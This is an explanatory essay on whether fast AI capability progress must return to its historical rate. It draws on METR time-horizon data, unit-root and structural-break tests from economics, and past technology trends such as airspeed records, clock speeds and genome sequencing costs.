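# Must fast AI progress slow to historical rates?

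## What does it mean to say that AI progress must return to a slower trend?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Such models have improved quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could handle software tasks that take a person about two seconds, and that by 2025 the company's o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person nearly two hours.

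Many people who look at this record expect progress to slow soon to a more ordinary pace, citing limits on data, money or ideas, or the way earlier booms faded. Others extrapolate the recent trend and expect it to continue or speed up. Both camps often don't say what they are measuring or what "slower" is compared with, and some of their disagreement disappears once they do.

### Three measures of progress

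The estimates for GPT-2 and o3 are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, timed skilled people attempting most of a set of 170 tasks. They then ran each model on the same tasks and found the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50 percent. The easiest tasks, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take people seconds. One of the hardest, making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. These times measure how hard a task is for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the models usually finish several times faster, and that the human times are those of someone new to the project,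 like a freelancer on a first day.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds it from 41 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark stops being useful within one to three years because models reach the top of it, so Epoch combines many benchmarks by comparing models that were tested on several of the same ones. A model scores higher if it does better on the harder benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

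Pretraining loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. As Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39. Pretraining loss is the average over a long text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Different companies' figures are hard to compare because developers use different data and cut text into different units, as Mowshowitz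 (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Level, rate and the logarithmic scale

The level of a measure is the value it has reached, and the rate of progress is how much it improves per year. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so its rate can be stated as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A quantity that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(365/T) in a year, which for 207 days is about 3.4.

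An ordinary chart handles such growth badly. The horizons of GPT-2 and o3 differ by a factor of 3,300, and on an axis tall enough for o3 every early model lies flat on the floor. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one second to two takes up as much height as the step from one hour to two. Steady doubling becomes a straight line and faster doubling a steeper one. A slowdown shows up as a bend towards the horizontal, though a line with a slight bend in it can still be climbing faster than almost anything else in the economy. (The ECI has no doubling time, and people give its pace in points per year. Loss is already a logarithm.)

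Researchers know how fast the time horizon grows better than they know how long it is. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 shortens horizons by a factor of four to six, but only changes the doubling time from 207 days to 204. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried.

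The difference also matters for what a "return" would look like, because going back to the old rate would not undo the gains from a faster period. Suppose horizons double every four months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months. In those two years they would double six times, a 64-fold rise, compared with about 11-fold at the old rate. After that, they would grow at the old rate but stay about six times longer than the old trend predicted, or roughly a year and a half ahead of it.

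### The four parts of the claim

Anyone who says that AI progress must slow to its historical trend needs to specify which measure of progress will slow, what it will be slower than, by when, and through what mechanism.

The choice of measure alone can determine whether AI progress looks stalled or very fast. Mowshowitz sees little difference in OpenAI's published loss figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over most of that period, METR's estimates of the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

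Benchmark results may also diverge from performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from METR's chart using ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of METR's November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

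When people call a trend in AI progress "slower", they compare it with at least five different rates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more and longer tasks, gives three of them, depending on the year the fit starts.

| Candidate for the "historical trend" | Doubling time | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 |
| AI time horizons since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 |
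| AI time horizons since 2024 | 89 days | 17 |
| Moore's law | about 2 years | 1.4 |
| World economy, at 3 percent a year | about 23 years | 1.03 |

By AI's earlier trend, most people mean the pace before 2024, when time horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's figure comes from a fit that runs into 2025 and so includes some of the faster period that followed, but a rough calculation from the early years gives nearly the same rate. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, which is 6.7 doublings in 49 months, or a little over seven months each.

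On the other measures, a return to the slower trend would mean a slowdown of a different size. The slope of the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, according to nostalgebraist (2024) in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, so a return would roughly halve it. For OpenAI's pretraining loss, a return would mean a sevenfold slowdown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

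Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That number has no obvious connection to the length of task a model can finish, so a forecaster who expects AI progress to settle at that pace has to explain why it would. Economic growth has a firmer connection to AI progress, because spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy forever. But this limit on spending does not determine how much progress each extra dollar produces.

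The claim that AI progress must slow can be tested only if it includes a date. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A slowdown that begins in 2027 could delay that by years. If the slowdown begins in 2035 instead, it will be too late to affect that milestone, but an undated prediction that progress must slow will still be correct.

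The rate that follows a slowdown depends on its cause, which is the part of the argument people most often leave out. David Rein, a METR researcher, said in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some inputs behind the trend may not last. Money and computing power for training have probably grown exponentially too, and at some point nobody may be able to pay for ever larger data centres. If that growth slows, progress could fall below the seven-month pace, since growing budgets contributed to that pace as well. If the recent extra speed instead came from a new training method that developers are now using to the full, a return to about seven months is a natural guess.

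### The two arguments

At its strongest, the argument for a return runs as follows.

1. On the chosen measure, AI now improves well above the rate of some longer, earlier period.
2. The extra speed comes from inputs that developers have raised faster than they can go on raising them: money, chips, human-written text, and reinforcement learning that started from a small base.
3. As the easy gains run out, each further gain takes more of these inputs.
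4. No new source of progress of comparable size will keep making up the difference.
5. Therefore the rate must fall eventually.
6. The limits will bind within the next few years.
7. Once they bind, the rate will settle near its earlier value.
8. Therefore progress will soon return to its historical rate.

People who extend the trend line can put their case in the same form.

1. The measure has grown exponentially for years and through many doublings, nearly twelve for the time horizon between GPT-2 and o3.
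2. The growth has outlasted a change in what drives it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the training that follows pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
3. The time horizon data have shown no sign of levelling off.
4. A line that has run straight for many years usually runs straight for another year or two.
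5. Nobody can date the coming limits well enough to overrule that regularity.
6. Therefore the best guess for the next year or two is the present rate, with some chance of a higher one if AI speeds up research on AI.

The claim that such lines usually continue has support even from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that warns of human extinction. Its article *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that forecasts of this kind often work and sometimes fail, but objects that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability in the world. The possibility of a higher rate is more contested. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) argues against runaway self-improvement.

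A reader can accept most of both lists, because the dispute is over timing. Hardly anyone denies that the rate must fall eventually, and a forecast of fast progress for the next two years is consistent with that. The step from "must slow eventually" to "will slow soon" needs the most support, since a limit can be certain and still be some way off. If tasks longer than a human career are meaningless, for example, the time horizon is capped at about 80,000 working hours. Reaching that cap from 16 hours would take a little over 12 doublings, or about four years at four months per doubling and seven years at seven months. We can't infer from the ceiling alone what will happen in 2027. The data so far can't show where a ceiling is either, because the early part of a curve that levels off looks exponential. METR warns that when such a curve is fitted to this kind of data, small differences in the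 numbers can produce wildly different end points.

The step to a particular earlier rate needs a defence of its own, and gets one less often.

### Who argues for a slowdown, and how

The best-known arguments for a slowdown are mostly arguments that it will come soon. The argument from S-curves is that growth which looks exponential is the lower half of a curve that will flatten. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania applied it to METR's data in a preprint in early 2026. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the Washington think tank FAI, dismisses the preprint as "exponential blindness" because new models that kept to the trend came out the same day. Market analysts, following the consultancy Gartner, speak of hype cycles, in which inflated hopes give way to disappointment. This is primarily a pattern in expectations, which capability may or may not follow. Economists who study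 innovation argue from diminishing returns, since in many fields each new advance has taken more research effort than the last. The best-known version of the argument from data comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in a talk in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet.

To argue from base rates is to judge a prediction by how often similar ones have come true. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued this way in September 2026 against predictions of an intelligence explosion. He recalled that a year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and by his account they ship software only moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users. He grants that one precedent doesn't guarantee a similar result in AI research, but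 thinks we should expect one by default.

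## How do mean reversion, a random walk and acceleration differ, and can data tell them apart?

The simplest argument for a slowdown is that AI progress has been unusually fast, and ordinary periods tend to follow unusual ones. This argument draws on two ideas with similar names. Regression to the mean results from how people choose which cases to look at. Mean reversion is a property of only some processes, and the AI record is far too short to show whether AI progress has it.

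### Regression to the mean

In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put both sexes on one scale, then averaged the heights of each pair of parents. The children were typically only two thirds as far from the population average of 68¼ inches as their parents were. Parents three inches above the average typically had children two inches above it, and the children of short parents were likewise closer to the average.

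This effect also appears when we start with sons and look at their parents, which a force pulling each generation towards the middle wouldn't explain. Galton found in the same table that a man three inches above the average typically had parents only one inch above it, and a son's height can't influence his parents'. (The parents' figure is smaller because the average of two parents varies less than one person's height.) Very tall people are tall partly by chance, so a group of the tallest people includes many who had good luck, and their relatives mostly don't share it. This is enough to produce the effect, although Galton attributed it to the influence of remote ancestors.

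With AI, the luck can be in the measurement. A year's measured rate of progress is the true rate plus an error, which might come from the choice of test tasks or from which models happened to come out before the cut-off. Somebody who singles out a year because its measured rate was the highest has probably picked one in which the error ran upwards. The best guess at the true rate is then

true rate ≈ average + r × (measured rate − average)

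where r is the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from real differences. Take an average of 1.7 doublings a year, or one every seven months, and a measured rate of 3, or one every four months. If half the variation is error, the best guess is about 2.4 doublings a year, or one every five months. If none of it is error, the guess stays at 3.

That corrects an estimate of past speed. It is a reason to expect a slowdown only if part of the measured speed was noise, or luck that won't repeat, such as several good ideas arriving in the same year.

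Measurement noise can probably explain only a small part of the recent speed-up. Over two years, METR's fit to data since 2024 implies 8.2 doublings of the time horizon, while its fit to data since 2019 implies 3.7. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon at one end, the margin ErnestScribbler estimated, would account for 1.2 of the 4.5 extra doublings. Selection is a bigger worry, because there are many benchmarks and possible starting dates, and people tend to quote the most striking combination.

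### A model of the growth rate

Mean reversion concerns what the true rate does next. Let g be this year's rate of progress, in doublings per year, and m its long-run average. A simple model is

next g = m + f × (g − m) + noise

The noise averages zero. The number f is the fraction of this year's gap from the average that carries over into next year. Much of the dispute over a return to the historical rate is about how large f is.

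If f is 0, none of the gap carries over, so a fast year doesn't help predict the next one. If f is between 0 and 1, the gap is multiplied by f each year, apart from noise, and halves in ln 0.5 / ln f years. The table starts from a doubling time of four months and assumes a long-run average of seven months.

| f | Half-life of the gap | Expected doubling time after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
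| 0.5 | 1 year | 5.9 months | 6.8 months |
| 0.8 | 3.1 years | 4.7 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 4.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 | none | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |

Mean reversion doesn't by itself imply a quick slowdown. For AI progress to return most of the way to its old rate within two years, f must be about 0.5 or lower. At 0.95, the rate reverts so slowly that extending the current trend would give good forecasts for years.

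When f is exactly 1, m drops out of the equation, and next year's rate is this year's rate plus noise. The rate then follows a random walk, with no average to return to. The best forecast for any future year is the present rate, but the uncertainty grows the further ahead you forecast. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, the forecast for nine years ahead has a standard deviation of 1.5. If f were 0.8, the standard deviation would never exceed about 0.83, by the formula σ/√(1 − f²), which appears in Hansen's (2012) lecture notes, *Structural Breaks*. A random walk therefore leaves a good chance that progress will become much slower or much faster than it is now.

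The notes also allow the average itself to jump at some date, which is called a structural break. The rate then reverts to the new average. If reasoning models raised the average, a forecaster can believe in mean reversion without expecting a return to the pace of 2019 to 2023.

In an accelerating process, the rate rises with the level reached, for instance because better AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 26 months, instead of the 40 they would take at a constant rate. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, which is physically impossible, so a forecaster who uses such a model has to say where it stops applying.

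Soon after a speed-up, these processes look much alike. Starting from a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows in one year by a factor of 6.7 under mean reversion with f at 0.8, 8 under a random walk (f = 1), and 10.4 if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. These figures differ by less than the factor of 2.3 by which measured horizons might be off. After two years the factors are 39, 64 and about 415, so at least the accelerating case should stand out.

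### Returning to a rate or to a line

A stronger kind of reversion applies to the level. Economists call a series trend-stationary if it always returns to a fixed trend line. After a fast spell lifts the series above that line, it must grow more slowly than the trend for a while.

If time horizons double every four months instead of every seven for two years, they end up about 2.6 doublings above the old trend line. To return to that line over the next two years, they would have to slow to one doubling every 28 months, a quarter of the historical rate. People who say that AI has run ahead of its trend and is due for a correction are therefore predicting, perhaps without meaning to, a much sharper slowdown than a return to the historical rate.

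In a random walk with drift, the level moves each year by an average step plus chance, and later years don't undo the chance part. This is the case f = 0 in the model above. The rate goes straight back to its average, but the level keeps everything it gained. (The case f = 1 is also a random walk, but one in the rate, and the two lead to very different forecasts after a fast year.)

Forecasts that extend a fixed trend line can be badly wrong. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, drew one line through US output per head in the 1950s and another through the 1960s, when growth was much stronger, and extended both to the 1980s. The lines ended far from each other and from actual output, and their error bands were much too narrow. The usual calculation assumes that the series stays close to its line, so the bands don't widen further into the future.

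Stock and Watson thought the evidence favoured a model in which US output keeps its past gains and losses while its growth rate varies around a stable average. They judged a model in which the growth rate itself wanders, with no stable average, to be a worse approximation. If AI behaved like the US economy, its rate of progress would return to its average without undoing earlier gains or losses. Stock and Watson also warned that nobody can tell with certainty from a finite series which kind of process produced it.

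### How the tests work

"Unit root" is the technical name for f = 1. The standard unit-root test, which the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller developed in 1979, estimates f and divides its distance below 1 by the estimate's standard error. If the result is large enough, the researcher rejects the unit root and concludes that the series reverts. Economists mostly run the test on levels, replacing the gap g − m with the distance from a trend line. The series then returns to that line if f is below 1 and keeps its gains and losses if f is 1.

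When the true f is near 1, ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, tends to estimate it too low, so a random walk tends to look as if it reverts. Statisticians have known about this bias since around 1950, according to Marcet and Jarocinski (2020). To guard against it, the test rejects a random walk only when the estimate is at least about 3 standard errors below 1, rather than the usual 2. The test also starts from the assumption that f is 1, so a failure to reject that assumption may only mean that there were too few data.

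The variance ratio, a method associated with the economist John Cochrane, compares how much a series varies over long and short intervals. In a random walk, ten-year changes have ten times the variance of one-year changes, because the random steps add up. In a mean-reverting series, some of the steps cancel, so ten-year changes have less than ten times the variance. Dividing the ten-year variance by ten times the one-year variance gives 1 for a random walk and 0.45 for a series with f = 0.8. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity* applied this method to productivity, and the results suggested that a non-negligible part of the quarterly change in productivity growth was permanent, which gives some support to the idea that a growth rate can wander. The ratio would be most useful over long intervals, but it is least reliable there, because twenty years of data contain only two separate ten-year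 changes.

To test for a structural break, a researcher fits one line to the whole series, then fits two lines, one before a chosen date and one after it. The F statistic measures how much better the two lines fit, with an adjustment because two lines always fit at least as well as one. If the date of the break is unknown, the researcher has to repeat the calculation for every candidate date. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen 2001) lists tests for breaks of unknown date, and tests that distinguish unit roots from broken trend lines, among the major innovations of the preceding fifteen years. A long argument about the American economy prompted much of that work.

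### The dispute over GDP

Until the 1980s, most economists saw recessions as temporary dips below a steady growth path. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested fourteen annual US series covering 60 to 100 years, including output, wages, prices and asset prices. They could reject a unit root only for unemployment. If output does have a unit root, it doesn't return to its earlier growth path after a recession or a boom.

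Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, reversed the verdict by allowing for one break. Suppose an economy follows a line until 1929, drops sharply, and then follows a parallel line lower down. If a single line is fitted through all the years, output stays above it for decades and then below it for decades, so it appears to have no tendency to return. Perron proved that such a break misleads the standard tests however long the series is. Once he allowed for a drop in 1929, he could reject the unit root in 11 of the 14 series. He could also reject it for quarterly postwar output after allowing for a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock. He concluded that only those two shocks had lasting effects and that all other movements around the line were temporary.

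The conclusion depends on treating the crash and the oil shock as outside events, not as large draws from the process that also produces ordinary booms and recessions. Forecasters face the same choice with AI, and they can't make it from the line on the chart. A forecaster who treats the arrival of reasoning models as a one-off sees steady progress before and after it and has no particular reason to expect another jump, while one who thinks AI research produces such jumps every few years sees a rate that wanders and expects more of them.

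### Choosing the break after seeing the data

Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (a measure similar to GDP), raised a different objection. Perron's calculations assumed that he had chosen his dates without looking at the series, but economists already knew that growth had slowed after 1973 before they tested for it.

To see how much this matters, Christiano generated a thousand artificial series that resembled postwar GNP but had no break. He searched each one for the date with the largest F statistic and then applied the usual test, which is meant to detect a break falsely 5 percent of the time. It detected a break in 98 percent of the series. With artificial data from a random-walk type of model, the figure rounded to 100 percent.

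The usual cut-off for the F statistic was 3.1, but Christiano found that it should be 10.2 for someone who searches every date. The largest value in the real data was 6.14, for the start of 1950. A value that large would turn up by chance about 0.5 percent of the time if the date had been chosen without looking at the data, but more than 40 percent of the time if it was picked as the best of all the dates. Searching a shorter period reduces the problem without removing it. When he searched only 1973 to 1978, with cut-offs already corrected for the small sample, a nominal 5 percent test still gave a false alarm in about 20 percent of cases.

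Later work partly restored Nelson and Plosser's conclusion. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, used the data to choose the break date and adjusted the test accordingly. Their evidence against a unit root was weaker than Perron's for many of the series, but stronger for a few, including real GNP. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, studied postwar output in seven rich countries. They couldn't reject a unit root for five, including the United States, and only Japan's output fitted a line with a shift in it. In three countries, output looked like a random walk whose average step shrank in the early 1970s. In a slowdown of this kind, the economy keeps its past gains and growth settles at a new rate.

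Large temporary shocks also make it harder to tell these processes apart. Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, point out that in standard theory wars and depressions have big effects that fade, whereas the break tests assume that the effects last. Even a real break takes time to confirm. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* describes how conclusions about whether growth had slowed since 1990 changed considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised the figures and new observations came in.

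Analysts who claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 saw the bend in the chart before they fitted separate lines to it, so an ordinary significance test will make the break look more certain than it is. The same problem arises when someone notices two disappointing releases and dates a slowdown to the first. A fair test has to account for the search for a break date or use data that arrived after someone proposed the date. Agreement between different measures also helps, as do formal comparisons of straight and bent trend lines like Epoch AI's, but measures that share many models and tasks are not independent evidence.

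### How much data would it take?

Suppose that the rate of AI progress really does revert, with f = 0.8, and that somebody has 20 yearly observations of it. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

√((1 − f²)/n) = √(0.36/20) ≈ 0.13

The true value of 0.8 is then 0.2/0.13, or about 1.5, standard errors below 1, but the unit-root test requires about 3. That would take a standard error of 0.067, or about 80 observations, and even then the test would often miss the reversion. Faster reversion takes fewer observations to detect. The same calculation gives 27 observations for f = 0.5 and 171 for f = 0.9.

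Estimates of f are also biased downward. A common approximation for the size of the bias is (1 + 3f)/n, where n is the number of observations. This is 0.2 when f is 1 and n is 20. So a random walk, which has no average to return to, would typically produce an estimate of about 0.8, which someone might present as evidence of mean reversion.

Measuring more often hardly helps to tell mean reversion from a random walk. If a fraction 0.8 of the gap between the rate and its average remains after a year, about 0.946 remains after a quarter, which is much closer to the random walk's value of 1 and so harder to distinguish from it. The test then needs about 323 quarterly observations, or 81 years of data. It needs a long period because the rate must have time to leave its average and return.

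A typical time-horizon fit uses about 15 frontier models, released over some six years. That gives 14 growth rates between successive models but only six years in which to observe any reversion, and on the formula above an f of 0.8 would lie less than one standard error from 1. Measurement error also biases the result. If METR's tasks happen to suit one model unusually well, progress up to that model looks too fast and progress after it looks too slow. Mean reversion produces the same pattern, so noisy horizons can make a constant rate appear to revert. This is another case of regression to the mean, which an analyst can easily mistake for a property of the process.

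Economists had far longer series and still couldn't agree on whether shocks to output are permanent. Christiano and Eichenbaum (1989), in *Unit Roots in Real GNP*, ask whether we know and whether we care, and their entire abstract is "No, and maybe not." One common statistical model of postwar output implied permanent shocks, while a slightly more flexible one implied a return to trend, and neither the data nor economic theory gave a convincing reason to prefer either. They thought nobody knows how far a surprise in output today should change the long-run forecast, even if "long run" means only five years. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, went back to Nelson and Plosser's series and found that the tests couldn't tell the rival models apart, even though the models differed greatly on how long shocks last.

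When data are this weak, the conclusion depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand. In *Reconsidering 'trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series'*, DeJong and Whiteman worked out what prior beliefs someone would need to conclude from Nelson and Plosser's data that most of the series are random walks. For many of the series, that person would have to start out believing that a return to trend was very unlikely.

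An analyst of AI progress is in a weaker position than any of these economists. With six years of data, failing to reject f = 1 is no evidence that the current pace will last, and an estimate below 1 is hardly evidence that it won't. Forecasters can't wait for 80 years of data, but they can borrow observations from other technologies if they assume that AI resembles them in the relevant way. The researchers Doyne Farmer and François Lafond pooled data in this way, using the cost histories of dozens of technologies to estimate how far such trends can be trusted.

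## What happened to other things that grew unusually fast?

Many technologies have far longer records than AI does. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 of them, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. They set aside 13 whose costs did not clearly fall, such as crude oil and nuclear power, and tested how well a simple rule would have forecast the costs of the other 53.

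### Forecasting 53 technologies from their own past

The rule treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. To test it, Farmer and Lafond started from a past year, averaged the previous five yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error should be roughly proportional to

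τ + τ²/m

The first term is the random variation that builds up before the forecast date. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, and it grows faster because a wrong rate pushes the forecast further off every year. With m = 5, the terms are 1 and 0.2 for a forecast one year ahead, so most of the error comes from random variation. For a forecast ten years ahead they are 10 and 20, so most of it comes from having the rate wrong.

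The real errors grew with the horizon in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model implied. The reason seems to be that good years cluster. Among the 45 technologies with usable estimates, 35 showed a positive link between one year's change and the next, and matching the errors took a correlation of about 0.45. (Averaging costs over each year can produce some of this link by itself.)

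If technologies had to slow down after unusually fast progress to return to their trend, the link between progress in one period and the next would be negative. Farmer and Lafond did not find a negative link, which is evidence against the idea that AI has run ahead of its trend and must now fall back to it.

They don't support extending the latest burst either. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of history, up to 16, the most they had enough data to test. If average rates had drifted much, the older years would have been misleading and a shorter window would have done better. Applied to AI, this favours METR's 196-day doubling time, fitted to data since 2019, over its 89-day doubling time, fitted to data since 2024. In the long run, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but for the first 11 years the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

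Two features of the sample limit how far this applies to AI. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and only five improved by more than about 12 percent a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically, and AI time horizons have grown faster than all five. Farmer and Lafond also used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, and left out the rest. A forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known which ones to leave out, so the rule would have predicted somewhat less well in practice.

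Their rule makes progress depend only on time. Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, ties it to production instead: every doubling of the number of units ever made cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. Béla Nagy and colleagues tested the competing rules in 2013 on nearly the same data, and Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's law and the generalized Moore's law as roughly tied for first place. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two rules' forecasts also tend to be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially too. While it does, the rules give much the same forecast, but their forecasts differ when production growth changes. If spending on AI levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower progress and Moore's law wouldn't, and these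 cost records hardly help to choose between them.

### What followed a sudden jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked instead for abrupt jumps in 38 trends, including the height of the tallest building and the speed of a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that counted as 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years.

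Researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, spread over 20 of the trends they studied. Only 14 of the jumps were both larger than a century's progress and clear breaks from a well-formed trend. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as loose upper bounds for trends in general.

In several cases, progress continued at a faster rate after a sudden jump, rather than resuming its old rate from a higher level. After the printing press arrived, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and it rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of a new compound in 1987. Growth in the land speed record increased from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year at about the time jet-powered cars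 appeared. That rate can't have lasted long, though, because the record has stood at 763 mph since 1997.

### Five fast spells and how they ended

Averages over many technologies don't show why particular trends lasted or failed. Five well-known cases cover most of the possible outcomes, but they can't establish how common each outcome is.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Fast rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
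| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year from 1956 | Zero since 1976 |
| Processor clock speed | Doubled every 3.6 years, 1985–1993 | Every 21 months, 1993–2002 | Once in 21 years, 2002–2024 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Halved every 20 months, 2001–2007 | Every 5 months, 2007–2011 | Every 33 months, 2011–2022 |
| Computing power | Doubled about every 30 years before the 1940s | Every 19 months, 1940–2001 | No return to the earlier rate |
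| Computing power used to train AI | Doubled every 2 years, 1959–2012 | Every 3.4 months, 2012–2017 | About every 6 months, 2012–2021 as a whole |

**Airspeed.** In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, which AI Impacts count as 19 years of progress at once. The record then climbed much faster than before, reaching 2,070 mph by 1965. A Lockheed SR-71 took it to 2,193 mph in 1976, and it has stayed there for 50 years. If it had kept rising even at the slow pre-1956 rate, it would now be almost 3,000 mph.

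Engineers in the 1950s knew that air friction would make faster aircraft too hot for aluminium. But the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 4,520 mph in 1967, so heat wasn't an absolute barrier. Demand for faster aircraft fell first, because missiles and satellites took over many of the jobs governments had wanted them for, and passengers weren't willing to pay for such speeds. A forecaster in 1960 could have listed the technical difficulties but would have struggled to predict when speeds would stop rising.

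**Clock speed.** A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it can take per second. It rose from 66 million in Intel's first Pentium, in 1993, to about 3 billion in late 2002. Smaller transistors made this possible because they switched faster and ran at lower voltages, which kept the heat under control. Eventually the voltages were so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistor. Running chips faster then made them hotter. The fastest desktop chips of 2024 reached 6.2 billion steps a second, in short bursts.

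Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, warned of this limit in 2001, saying that chips on their current path would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel kept planning faster chips, but cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium in 2004. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, from 125 million in that year's Pentium 4 to 208 billion in Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 AI chip. Designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel, which suits AI. Someone who correctly predicted in 2000 that clock speeds would stall would have been badly wrong to conclude that computing would stall too.

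**Genome sequencing.** Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which draws on figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Most of the fall came in one burst. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* reports a drop of about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, from roughly $7 million to under $8,000. NHGRI links the burst to its sequencing centres' switch to a new type of machine. The new machines read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel, and the centres could make the switch to them only once.

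Progress after 2011 was slower than it had been before 2007. At the end of the burst, sequencing was about 170 times cheaper than it would have been on the old trend, but by 2022 it was only about 27 times cheaper. Sequencing therefore lost part of its lead over the old trend, though most of the gain remained. The new machines were on sale before the burst, and a careful observer could have seen that replacing the old ones would bring a one-off gain, though the size of that gain was much harder to guess.

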